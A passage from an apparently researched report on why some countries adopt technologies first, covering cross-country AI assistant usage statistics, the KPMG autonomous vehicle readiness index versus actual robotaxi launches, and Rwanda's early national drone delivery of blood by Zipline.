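Much of this gap comes from differences in internet access. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives roughly 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, which cuts the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Part of that drop may reflect Microsoft's own adjustment for internet access.

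### How the companies count

Three companies publish figures that compare countries, and each counts something different.

| Company | What it counts | What it publishes | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 who used any of 19 AI sites and apps | A percentage for each economy | Users of products not on the list |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude, relative to the working-age population | An index in which 1 means a proportional share | Users of every other assistant |
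| OpenAI | Messages per person from consumer ChatGPT accounts | Ranks, without the underlying rates | Company accounts and users of other assistants |

Singapore scores high on all three measures, which is reassuring because the companies' data are likely to have different errors. Claude's users, for example, probably include an unusually large share of programmers, while Microsoft's count includes anyone who tried a chatbot once.

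Microsoft's figures are the most complete, but they depend on a long series of estimates. Its products record visits to AI sites and apps on some people's devices. The company then scales these data up to the whole population, correcting for internet access, population and the share of devices that run other operating systems. The less common Microsoft's software is in a country, the more the result depends on these corrections or, in parts of Africa, on regional averages.

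China is a bigger problem for a forecaster because it is one of the two leading developers of AI. Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's product list includes several Chinese assistants, such as DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in the country. Microsoft's figure for China is therefore probably too low. The limited coverage also makes the growth rates doubtful for Iran and Russia, which are both among the fifteen fastest-growing economies in Microsoft's data.

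### From jobs to countries

Office work is the most obvious explanation for these differences, because AI assistants mainly help with reading, writing, analysis and code. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this idea for 141 countries as "national exposure", which measures how much of a country's work current AI could speed up.

The calculation starts from existing scores for individual occupations, produced by researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. They took a Polish list of 29,753 work tasks and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers trained a model on the corrected answers to score the remaining tasks. They then averaged the task scores within each occupation.

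Murugan and colleagues combined the occupations into 40 broad groups and weighted each group by the number of people who work in it:

exposure = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + c₄₀e₄₀) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₀)

Here e is a group's exposure score and c is the number of the country's workers in that group. Suppose there were only three groups, with invented scores of 0.5 for office workers, 0.3 for shop and service workers and 0.15 for farmers. A country with 60 percent office workers, 30 percent service workers and 10 percent farmers would have an exposure of 0.41. Swapping the shares of office workers and farmers would lower it to 0.23.

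Exposure to AI ranges from 0.14 in Burundi, where subsistence farming dominates, to 0.37 in Singapore and in Luxembourg, which has a large financial sector. White-collar workers make up 74 percent of the workforce in Singapore, 61 percent in America, 14 percent in India and 3 percent in Burundi. White-collar share alone explains 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, so the two measures are nearly equivalent.

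The method gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so a bookkeeper who works on paper in Burundi counts as just as exposed as one who uses accounting software in Luxembourg. Murugan and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other sets of occupation scores, both built on American job descriptions, and got almost the same ranking. But all three versions assume that jobs are alike across countries. The ranking omits China, Canada and Saudi Arabia for lack of detailed employment data.

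### Does exposure predict use?

Exposure predicts use well when the comparison includes both poor and rich countries. Murugan and colleagues compared exposure with one week of Claude use in February 2026, OpenAI's country ranks for 2025 and Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026. A country whose exposure was 0.10 higher, roughly the difference between Vietnam and the United States, had about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. In Microsoft's figures, the share of people using AI was about 20 percentage points higher in such a country.

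Murugan and colleagues measured the fit with R², the fraction of the variation between countries that a fitted formula accounts for. An R² of 1 means the formula reproduces every country's figure exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average for every country.

| Predictors | Anthropic (114 countries) | OpenAI (88 countries) | Microsoft (106 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
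| Exposure | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| White-collar share | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Income per person | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| White-collar share and income | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Income alone predicts Claude and ChatGPT use better than exposure does, and it predicts Microsoft's measure roughly as well. Adding white-collar share to income improves the fit slightly, most of all for Microsoft's measure. Adding exposure to those two improves it by at most 0.001, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by calculating exposure. Exposure may still be part of the reason people use AI, but it overlaps so heavily with white-collar share that a regression can't separate their effects.

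These results also overstate the support for the theory. Murugan and colleagues measured the fit on the same countries they used to fit their formulas, so the figures describe current use and are not a test of a forecast. Mixing rich and poor countries makes the fit look better, but a forecaster predicting which countries will lead needs to get the order right near the top.

Among the leading economies, exposure predicts AI use no better than chance. Murugan and colleagues give exposure scores for 20 of the top 25 economies on Microsoft's list for the first quarter of 2026. AI use was above 40 percent in eight of the 20 and below in the other twelve. Ranking the 20 by exposure puts 48 percent of the pairs in the right order. Norway, France, Australia, the United States and Japan all have exposures between 0.316 and 0.323, but use ranged from 48.6 percent in Norway to 22.5 percent in Japan.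 The historical baseline has the same weakness.

### What differs between similar countries

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) offers some clues about why AI use differs between European countries with similar jobs. It uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. Interviews avoid the problems of Microsoft's device data, and they show whether people used AI for work. On average 12 percent did, from under 3 percent in some countries to about a quarter in others. These levels are now out of date, but the differences between countries are still informative.

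Workers in more exposed occupations were much more likely to use generative AI, as the theory predicts. The link was stronger among workers with a university-level education, those whose jobs involved a lot of analysis and problem-solving, and those with a say in how their workplace was run. Workplace size made no difference.

The link was also stronger in countries where more workers regularly used computers, where employers provided more training, and where more jobs involved abstract tasks. Henseke attributes this to how easily generative AI fits into work that people already do on a computer. An office clerk who works mostly on paper might have tasks that AI could do in principle but no convenient way to use it.

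Henseke does not highlight national wealth among the country-level factors, but wealth may still matter. Richer European countries tend to have more computers at work and more training, and 35 countries are too few to separate these influences reliably. The study adds a way to rank countries with similar incomes. A forecaster could collect figures on computer use at work before a new AI product comes out, whereas a label such as "digitally advanced" might just describe whichever countries turned out to lead.

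Researchers disagree about how much employers affect workers' use of AI. Bick and colleagues, whose survey Henseke cites, found that American workers use generative AI more than Europeans do, largely because of differences in the workforce, the mix of firms and how much employers encourage its use. Henseke puts more weight on workers' own skills and influence. Both may be right, since a company that trains its staff is probably also more likely to encourage them to use AI.

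### Why the Emirates lead

The Emirates are the largest exception to the theory based on jobs. Their exposure is 0.281, about the same as Brazil's and lower than America's 0.323. The formula fitted to Microsoft's data therefore predicts that AI use in the Emirates would be about 9 percentage points below the American level, but in the first quarter it was 39 points above.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes high adoption in the Emirates and other leading countries, such as Singapore and Norway, to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* adds that the Emirates has run a summer camp on AI for seven years and that about 67 percent of people there trust AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. These explanations are plausible, but both came after the Emirates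 had taken the lead. One test is whether other countries have similar policies but use AI less. Trust may also have risen because so many people use AI.

The makeup of the population could matter too. According to Henseke, a study of web traffic by Liu and Wang found that people use generative AI more in countries with younger populations, better digital infrastructure and more fluent English. The Emirates have a young, largely foreign workforce that often communicates in English, and English is Singapore's main working language.

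Wealth and a foreign workforce aren't enough to explain the Emirates' lead, since other Gulf states rank lower. Qatar has both, but it ranked 10th in the first quarter with 41.8 percent. Saudi Arabia ranked 25th in the second quarter, after climbing five places. Something more specific to the Emirates, perhaps government policy, seems to contribute. Some of the lead may also come from Microsoft's counting method, because a country with many business travellers and temporary residents may have more active devices than its official population suggests.

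### Why the United States ranks low

Americans get little head start from having OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at home, because these companies release their assistants in most countries at about the same time. That leaves demand to explain differences in use, and American demand looks ordinary for a rich country. The United States has about the same exposure to AI as Belgium and Australia, and Americans trust AI much less than people in the Emirates do.

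Microsoft's figure for the United States may also be too low. Bick and colleagues found that 43 percent of American workers used generative AI at work by early 2026. Since about seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, these workers alone would make up about 30 percent of the working-age population. Microsoft's estimate for all users, including students and people who use AI only at home, was only slightly higher, at 31.3 percent. The survey may have overrepresented people who are keen on technology, or Microsoft may undercount American users because many of them have iPhones and Macs, which it can observe less directly.

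Ranking 21st is weak evidence that the United States is slow to adopt AI. A few more percentage points would have moved it up to around 15th, where Canada is. The comparison with the leaders is also somewhat unfair, since Singapore is a single city and the United States includes both San Francisco and large rural areas. Still, no reasonable correction would bring the American average close to 60 percent.

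### Depth of use and AI agents

A country could rank high because many people there have tried AI once or twice, even though its economy uses AI less than that of a country with fewer but heavier users.

Evidence on how deeply people use AI is patchy. In a Microsoft survey covered by Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66 percent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, compared with 58 percent worldwide. That lead is much smaller than Singapore's lead in the number of users, though people's opinions of their own work are a rough measure. OpenAI's figures on reasoning per subscriber give a quite different order, with poorer countries at the top. According to Nam, people in the Global South use AI more for learning and building skills, while those in the North use it more for shopping, looking things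 up and getting feedback.

Few comparisons of AI agent use across countries exist. *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (Combs, 2026) reports on a comparison of eight countries in which the Emirates were again near the top, but eight countries are too few for a world ranking. Microsoft has better data from GitHub, its site for sharing code, where developers accepted 83,000 sets of code changes associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. However, Microsoft gives these figures only for the world as a whole.

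The closest thing to a national measure of programmers' AI use is how often developers upload code, which AI tools have helped increase. In the first quarter of 2026, uploads rose 129 percent from a year earlier in Japan and 78 percent worldwide. Japan then ranked 48th in the share of people using AI, so its programmers may have been adopting AI tools much faster than that ranking suggests.

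## Did forecasts of where driverless cars would arrive first come true?

Forecasters were right that the United States would be among the first countries with driverless cars, but one detailed ranking badly misjudged China. The accounting firm KPMG's *2020 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index* placed Singapore, the Netherlands and Norway at the top of 30 countries, with the United States 4th, the United Arab Emirates 8th and China 20th. By early December 2026, robotaxis in the United States, China and the Emirates were carrying paying passengers without a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car ready to take over. KPMG's top three were not known to have any such service. The industry managers surveyed for *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, came closer. Nearly all of their support in 2023 went to North America and China, but McKinsey had asked them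 about highway driving, not taxis.

### How KPMG ranked the countries

KPMG published its index in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The last edition combines 28 measures in four groups, or "pillars". The policy pillar has seven, including how freely companies may test driverless cars and whether a single agency is in charge. The technology pillar has nine, including patents, company headquarters and investment. Infrastructure has six, such as charging points, 4G coverage and road quality. Consumer acceptance also has six, such as the share of people who live in cities with trials and the share who have used a ride-hailing app.

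On each measure the best country scores 1, the worst scores 0 and the rest fall in between:

score = (country's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

KPMG adds up the scores within each pillar and rescales them so that every pillar is worth up to nine points. A country that led on everything would have 36. Singapore came first with 25.45 and Brazil last with 5.49. Much of the order in between depended on small differences, with less than three points separating the United Kingdom in 9th place from France in 19th.

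The table shows the top ten and China. The dates are when any member of the public could first order a paid ride without a safety driver.

| 2020 rank | Country | 2019 rank | Score | Paid driverless rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singapore | 2 | 25.45 | None known |
| 2 | Netherlands | 1 | 25.22 | None known |
| 3 | Norway | 3 | 24.25 | None known |
| 4 | United States | 4 | 23.99 | Since 2020 |
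| 5 | Finland | 6 | 23.58 | None known |
| 6 | Sweden | 5 | 23.17 | None known |
| 7 | South Korea | 13 | 22.71 | None known |
| 8 | United Arab Emirates | 9 | 22.23 | Since 2025 |
| 9 | United Kingdom | 7 | 21.36 | None known |
| 10 | Denmark | Not ranked | 21.21 | None known |
| 20 | China | 20 | 16.42 | Since 2022 |

### Where robotaxis carry paying passengers

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in some 20 cities, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists commercial services in China, the United States, Dubai and Abu Dhabi, but only trials in Europe, Japan and South Korea.

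Driverless rides opened to the public in the United States before they did in China. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began offering them near Phoenix in October 2020, a few months after KPMG's last edition. By June 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*. In China, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022.

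Abu Dhabi followed in November 2025, when the Chinese company WeRide removed the safety staff from cars that passengers order through Uber. In March 2026 RTA, Dubai's transport authority, announced commercial services by WeRide and by Baidu's Apollo Go. By August, Uber customers in Dubai could order Baidu's fully driverless cars, according to TradeArabia's *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go cars in Dubai* (2026).

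Three countries is a minimum, because a small operator can remove its safety drivers without attracting much notice. Several other countries meet part of the definition. Switzerland's first robotaxi service open to the public has taken bookings in the Furttal valley near Zurich since 28 September 2026, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). It began with three cars and fares far below those of ordinary taxis, but Corriere del Ticino's *Arrivano i robotaxi anche in Svizzera* (2026) notes that a safety driver stays on board. In Estonia, automated cars already drive around Tallinn without a safety driver, according to Kugoth's *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (2026), but that alone does not make them a paid taxi service.

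Singapore is also close. Grab, the region's main ride-hailing company, planned to open a service in the Punggol district to the public in the last quarter of 2026 and charge commercial fares (CNA, *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol*, 2026). In September the cars there still had safety operators (CNA, *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions*, 2026). Riyadh's first public rides, in October 2025, also had an operator aboard (Payne, *Uber-WeRide Robotaxi Rides in Riyadh*, 2025).

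The larger European countries are further behind. Spain issued its first Level 4 permit in September 2026, for 20 supervised cars in Madrid, and the target for commercial rides is the end of the year (Popa, *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit* (2026)). In August, Waymo was still planning its service in Munich (Euronews, *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxi in Munich* (2026)). In London, Waymo and the British company Wayve were competing to launch first (Digital Journal, *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (2026)).

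### How well did the ranking do?

If the United States, the Emirates and China count as early and the other 27 countries as late, there are 81 pairs of one early and one late country. The 2020 ranking put the United States above 24 of the late countries, the Emirates above 21 and China above 10. That is 55 of the 81 pairs in the right order, a score of 0.68.

A score of 0.68 is better than chance but could easily be luck. Three countries can occupy 4,060 different sets of places in a list of 30, and 710 of those sets score at least as well, so a random list would do at least as well as KPMG's about 17 percent of the time. To get below 5 percent, the ranking would have needed 66 correct pairs. The 2019 edition, which ranked 25 countries, did worse, with 39 of 66 pairs in the right order, a score of 0.59.

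Reclassifying Singapore alone could change the conclusion. If it counted as early, with or without safety operators, the 2020 score would rise to 0.78, and only about 4 percent of random lists would score as high. If Spain, which ranked 22nd, also counted as early, the score would fall back to 0.68.

The same calculation works for each pillar separately.

| Ranking | United States | Emirates | China | Correct pairs | Score |
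|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 4 | 8 | 20 | 55 | 0.68 |
| Policy and legislation | 6 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 0.64 |
| Technology and innovation | 2 | 22 | 20 | 43 | 0.53 |
| Infrastructure | 9 | 4 | 22 | 52 | 0.64 |
| Consumer acceptance | 6 | 4 | 16 | 61 | 0.75 |

Of the four pillars, technology was the worst predictor of which countries got driverless cars early, even though two of the three early countries are home to nearly all the leading operators. Consumer acceptance was the best predictor, but a random list would do at least as well about 9 percent of the time, and with four pillars, one was fairly likely to look good by chance.

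### Tests and taxi apps

The measures that seem most directly related to preparing for driverless cars did no better than chance. KPMG gave its top mark for regulation to Australia, Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore because they supported driverless cars and put few restrictions on testing. None of the four was early to get driverless cars, and the regulation measure alone scores 0.54. The share of people living near test areas scores 0.46. Everyone in Singapore and 81 percent of people in the Netherlands lived near one, while China's share was tiny.

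Testing may still help, since with only three early countries, a high or low score could easily be luck. But KPMG mostly measured whether governments let companies test, not whether they let them carry paying passengers without a driver. The Netherlands, for example, had a legal framework for driverless cars and many trials, yet its government's attempts to test a driverless car and award it a driving licence had failed.

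The best of the 28 measures was the share of people who had used a ride-hailing app. Finland had the highest share, followed by China, Singapore, the Emirates and the United States. This measure alone puts 76 of the 81 pairs in the right order, a score of 0.94, although it made up only about 4 percent of the index. A plausible reason is that robotaxi companies need customers who already order cars by phone. In several places, they find these customers through an existing app. For example, WeRide reaches passengers in Dubai through Uber, and the service in Singapore is Grab's.

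That result is somewhat suspect because it emerged only from comparing all 28 measures after the event. About one random list in 250 would score 0.94 or better, but the best of 28 unrelated random lists would do so about one time in ten. The next countries on the measure offer a fairer test. Britain and Spain rank just after the United States, and companies are preparing to launch in both, as they are in Singapore. But Finland ranked first and has no known service, while Germany ranked near the bottom and may soon have one in Munich.

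### Why China ranked 20th

KPMG divided several measures by population, which penalised large countries. The United States had 420 headquarters of companies working on driverless cars, 44 percent of those KPMG tracked, but scored 0.12. Israel had 84 and scored 1 because it had far more per person. China scored 0.002 on the same measure. Its patent score implies that it had roughly 4,000 patents, nearly as many as Germany's 4,291, but China scored 0.05 for patents and Germany 0.85.

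To launch a driverless taxi service, a company needs enough engineers and money to build one working system. A large country can supply those even if they are a small part of its economy, so the company doesn't need its home country to have many patents per person. Dividing by population makes sense for judging how innovative a country is for its size.

Still, this scaling explains only some of the miss. If China had received full marks for headquarters, patents and investment, and nothing else had changed, its total would have risen from 16.42 to 19.36, moving it from 20th to 17th and raising the index's score from 0.68 to 0.72.

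Much of the remaining gap came from scoring countries as a whole. China scored poorly on broadband, the quality of its technology infrastructure and access to the latest technology, and came last on open data. But a robotaxi needs good roads and a good connection only in the districts where it operates, so Wuhan could be ready while much of rural China was not. KPMG used national scores even though it noted that companies might confine Level 4 vehicles to areas with adequate digital infrastructure.

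The index also left out market size. Ranking the 30 countries by population alone would have put about 60 of the 81 pairs in the right order, slightly better than the full index, because China would have come first and the United States third. But it would also have put India second and Brazil fourth, and neither is close to having robotaxis. Ranking by income per person would have avoided placing those two so high, but it would have put China near the bottom.

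The Emirates have around 11 million people, and KPMG found no patents for them, so neither market size nor home-grown companies would have pointed to them. Their robotaxis are mostly Chinese. WeRide's third-quarter report, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), shows that about 600 of the company's more than 2,300 robotaxis were in the Middle East and that more than 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue came from outside China. KPMG's government measures did give a useful hint, because the Emirates ranked second on the government's readiness for change, on its long-term orientation, and on how efficiently companies could challenge regulations in court.

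A strong domestic company does not guarantee an early launch at home either. Motional, the self-driving unit of South Korea's Hyundai Motor Group, began a paid driverless service in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). South Korea ranked 7th in the index, and the IEA found only tests in the country.

Finally, the index covered only 30 countries. KPMG did not rank Saudi Arabia, Switzerland or Estonia, though all three had automated cars on public roads by 2026, well ahead of many countries on the list. The index's score of 0.68 does not account for these omissions, so it would stay the same even if Riyadh's cars began running without safety operators and Saudi Arabia joined the early countries.

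### What industry managers expected

In 2021 McKinsey asked industry decision makers which region would be first to have a Level 4 system for highway driving. Fifty-eight percent chose North America. When McKinsey repeated the survey in the summer of 2023, respondents were evenly split between North America and China. McKinsey attributes the shift to the Chinese government's support, more investment in research and data, and consumers who were open to new technology.

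Those two places led on robotaxis, so the managers had the right candidates. Their task was easier than KPMG's because they were choosing among a few large regions, and by 2021 Waymo was already running driverless taxis near Phoenix. Confidence in China grew after Baidu had started its paid service, so it was partly a reaction to events. The Emirates don't appear in either result.

Highway driving in private cars has advanced more slowly than robotaxis, so the answers are hard to score directly. Mercedes-Benz offered the first Level 3 system in 2021 but left it out of its latest models in early 2026, and the IEA reports a wider shift towards Level 2 systems, with China as an exception. Driverless trucks may be the nearest equivalent. They first began commercial work on public roads in the United States in 2025, and early services have since appeared in China and Europe. That fits the majority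 view of 2021 somewhat better than the even split of 2023, but McKinsey's question was not about trucks.

Forecasters made bigger mistakes about dates. In 2019 the head of Ford admitted that the company had expected driverless cars too early. McKinsey's respondents moved their expected dates back by two to three years between the two surveys, and by 2023 they expected large-scale robotaxi service by 2030. Digital Journal's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) reported that European trials about to begin in June 2026 were seven years behind schedule. The delays also changed the order in which places got driverless cars, since American and Chinese companies kept expanding while Europe waited.

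### Did KPMG mean it as a forecast?

KPMG described its index as a measure of preparedness, intended mainly for public bodies responsible for roads and transport, and never said that countries would get driverless cars in the order of its ranking. It hoped that governments would learn from one another. It also defined driverless vehicles broadly enough to include buses and trucks. Norway looked advanced in 2020 because Oslo had three driverless bus routes, which ran on quiet roads at no more than 20 kilometres an hour. By that definition Norway had driverless vehicles early, but it gets no credit in a score based on robotaxis.

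KPMG's own specialists were more cautious than its ranking might suggest. Although the Netherlands ranked second, KPMG's Dutch specialist thought that rare situations the technology could not yet handle would probably delay self-driving on the country's public roads. The Singaporean specialist expected driverless vehicles to serve freight and public transport before personal travel. Both comments were better guides to the next six years than the two countries' rankings.

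The defence is partly fair, but KPMG also said the index assessed countries "in the race for autonomous vehicles", and it justified its measures by their effect on adoption. For example, it counted electric cars and charging points because it thought introducing driverless vehicles would be very difficult without them. If such factors matter as much as the weights imply, countries that have more of them should tend to adopt driverless cars first. A government that used the index to decide what to improve was relying on that link, even if it never treated the ranking as a prediction. MasterCard's scores for cashless payments had the same weakness.

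A better defence is that readiness might affect how widely a country uses robotaxis once they arrive, even if it doesn't affect who gets them first. Small countries could catch up quickly in cars per person. Waymo had about 3,500 cars in June 2026, according to Axios, or roughly ten for every million Americans. Singapore could match that rate with about 60 cars. The Emirates are probably well past it already, if most of WeRide's 600 cars in the Middle East are there.

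## Why did drone delivery reach national scale first in Rwanda?

Rwanda had the first national drone delivery network because fast delivery of blood was very valuable there, and because the same government ran the health service, paid for the flights and controlled the airspace. Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to two Rwandan hospitals in October 2016, according to Commercial UAV News. Its drones now serve more than 800 health facilities and deliver 75 percent of the blood supply outside the capital, Kigali, DroneXL reports. Rankings of countries by drone readiness came out after those first flights, and the most famous forecast was about drone delivery to American shoppers.

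### What forecasters expected

In December 2013, Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, told *60 Minutes* that the company might be delivering parcels by drone in four or five years. In CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), he says the service could not start before 2015, the earliest he expected rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Gizmodo's *Amazon Promised Drone Delivery in Five Years… Five Years Ago* (2018) pointed out that Amazon still had no such service five years later. Bezos described drones that would fly themselves to a set of coordinates, and Zipline's were doing that in Rwanda within three years. But he was too optimistic about the rules, because the FAA had still not finished its general rule for such flights at the start of December 2026.

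The best-known ranking of countries is the Drone Readiness Index from the consultancy Drone Industry Insights (DRONEII). It first appeared in DRONEII's *The Drone Regulation Report 2019* (2019), three years after Zipline's first flights in Rwanda, so it could not have forecast them. The 2020 edition ranked Singapore first, Poland second and the United Arab Emirates third (Radovic, 2020, *DRONEII*). None of the three has a national delivery network.

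The index would have been a poor guide even if it had come out earlier, because it covers only regulation. Its six criteria cover matters such as which flights a country permits, how companies get permission and how drones share the sky with crewed aircraft, but not whether anyone needs faster deliveries or who would pay for them. One criterion gives points for having updated drone rules in the past 24 months, so a country that got its rules right early and left them alone can lose points. That may be one reason the leaders change so often. By 2022 Australia, Belgium and Norway were on top, and Singapore and the Emirates had dropped sharply, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Australia, Belgium and Norway most prepared for drone operations*.

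Only a few African countries appear in the index. The 2019 edition covered Rwanda and South Africa, and DRONEII added Nigeria in 2020 and Malawi in 2024. DRONEII's *The Drone Regulation Report 2024* (2024) profiles 23 countries in detail, none of them African.

A separate index with the same name, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University Africa and Georgetown University, did concentrate on Africa. In *Drone readiness index*, Kabagamba, Nzaramba and colleagues (2017) looked for factors that successful projects had in common, using Zipline's work in Rwanda as one of their two main examples, and scored African countries on them. In the *Proceedings of the 2017 ITU Kaleidoscope* (2017), Mauritius scored highest, at 0.94 out of 1, followed by South Africa (0.90), Tanzania (0.85) and Rwanda (0.84). Three of the nine components measured existing drone projects and their economic and social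 impact, so Rwanda scored well partly because Zipline was already there. It still ranked below Mauritius and South Africa, which are much richer but have no national network.

### Who started when

| Start | Country | Service |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Rwanda | Zipline flies blood to hospitals |
| April 2019 | Ghana | Zipline flies blood, vaccines and medicines to clinics |
| April 2019 | Australia | Wing, owned by Google's parent company, delivers small purchases to homes in Canberra |
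| 2021 | China | Meituan, a food delivery company, flies takeaways in Shenzhen |
| 2023 | United States | Delivery companies begin BVLOS flights without observers posted along the route |

The important step for drone delivery is flying beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). A company that must keep every drone in view needs staff all along the route, which costs more than sending a van.

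Zipline made its millionth delivery in Ghana in April 2024, according to Drone News Africa's *Zipline has completed 1 million commercial deliveries* (2024), and announced its two-millionth in January 2026 (Zipline, 2026). The first million took 2,684 days and the second took 699. The total had reached 2.5 million by July, according to *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026). *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026) reports that by early November the company had made more than a million deliveries that year around Dallas and Fort Worth alone, so its worldwide total was probably about three million. Wing had made "well over one million" deliveries by June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026).

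Rwanda was the first country with nationwide drone delivery, but on these figures the United States has almost certainly overtaken it by a wide margin in number of deliveries. Drones made half as many deliveries in one Texan metropolitan area in ten months as Zipline made in all countries in its first nine years.

### Why the flights were worth paying for

Hospitals struggle to keep the right blood in stock because they need several types, blood expires, and nobody knows which patient will need which type. According to *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood*, the World Health Organization classes a need for blood within 60 minutes as an emergency. A hospital more than an hour from the blood bank must either stock every type or risk a patient dying before a driver arrives.

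Nisingizwe and colleagues studied 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered by drone between March 2017 and December 2019. The average delivery took 49.6 minutes, including packing, according to *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*. That was 79 minutes faster than the estimated time by road, or 98 minutes faster than the Google Maps estimate. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the hospital.

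Fast delivery also lets hospitals share one stock of blood. Suppose 20 hospitals each use an average of one unit of a rare blood type a week, and demand follows a Poisson distribution, so its standard deviation is the square root of the average. A hospital that wants a cushion of two standard deviations keeps 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 units, so the 20 hospitals hold 60. A single store serving all 20 needs 20 + 2 × √20, or about 29. With about half the stock, less blood expires. Nisingizwe and colleagues found that 67 percent fewer units expired after the drones arrived, according to *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*.

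Early drone flights were expensive, so they had to carry something valuable. Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System* puts the company's cost per delivery at 300 dollars originally and 12 dollars now. Few people would pay 300 dollars to have a takeaway flown to them, but a health ministry might pay it to get blood to a woman bleeding after childbirth. As the cost fell, ordinary shopping became a possible market, and the advantage moved towards countries with many customers who order online. Rwanda was first in 2016, but it would not necessarily be first if drone delivery were starting now.

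### Why Rwanda and not somewhere similar

Rwanda was easy to cover because it is small. Zipline's early drones could fly a round trip of 150 kilometres with 1.5 kilograms of blood, according to *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle in the Logistics of Pandemic Vaccination*. One base could therefore serve everything within 75 kilometres, an area of about 17,700 square kilometres, or two thirds of Rwanda. Zipline opened a base at Muhanga in 2016 and another at Kayonza in 2018, and together they reached most of the country. The United States would need more than 500 bases. Small countries therefore have an advantage when deployment is measured by national coverage rather than by the first city launch, which favours large countries, as with robotaxis.

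Zipline also had only one customer to persuade, because it contracted with the government, which could direct hospitals to order blood by drone. In the United States it would have had to negotiate with separate hospital groups, each with its own suppliers, before it had enough orders to keep a base busy.

Rwanda also had little crewed air traffic. In 2019 it became the first country with more autonomous drone flights than crewed flights, according to Unmanned Airspace's *African Drone Forum*. Zipline's own flights contributed to this, but it was possible only because few other aircraft were flying. Where small planes are rare, a drone that cannot detect them is much less dangerous.

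Finally, the government was willing. According to Drone News Africa, Zipline had been "knocking on doors in search of partners" when Rwanda came forward. Rwanda's much-praised drone rules let a company fly if it proves that it meets set safety standards. The government approved them in January 2018, 15 months after the first deliveries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety*. The service therefore began with a decision about one operator.

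Rwanda had all of these advantages at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. Comparing it with nearby countries helps a little. Malawi's government began a drone programme with UNICEF in 2016, and a Tanzanian aviation official said the country had used Rwanda's rules as a model, according to the World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones*. Both countries have bad roads and little air traffic, but neither is among the five African countries where Commercial UAV News says Zipline operates. Friendly rules and a need for drones were evidently not enough without a government willing to sign a contract and keep paying.

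A careful forecaster in 2015 could have listed small, poor countries with bad roads and a national blood service. That list would have been better than one ranked by income, although Rwanda's case also involved leapfrogging, and few people knew where to look for such cases. To pick Rwanda from the list, the forecaster would have needed to know which government would agree to drone delivery, which Zipline itself learned by asking.

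### Did the drones save lives?

The evidence on delivery times and wasted blood is fairly good, but published figures for maternal deaths from postpartum haemorrhage are inconsistent. Doctors often treat this heavy bleeding after childbirth with a transfusion.

DroneXL reports that University of Pennsylvania researchers found an 88 percent reduction in these deaths at facilities that Zipline serves. The review *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* cites a 51 percent reduction in deaths in hospital, from analyses made with Rwanda's health ministry, but treats the figure as unconfirmed because it has appeared only outside peer-reviewed journals. The newsletter Wyde describes a retrospective study from February 2026 in which deaths fell by 46 percent, and illness and complications fell by 51 percent.

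The last two sources may describe the same research, with one of them confusing mortality and morbidity, or they may describe two studies that happened to produce the same number. Either way, both suggest that deaths fell by about half. The 88 percent figure is much harder to reconcile with them, because it implies that 12 of every 100 women who would have died still did, compared with about 50 on the other estimates. Few women die of haemorrhage in any one hospital, so a handful of deaths can change the percentage a lot, and a different choice of hospitals or years could explain much of the gap.

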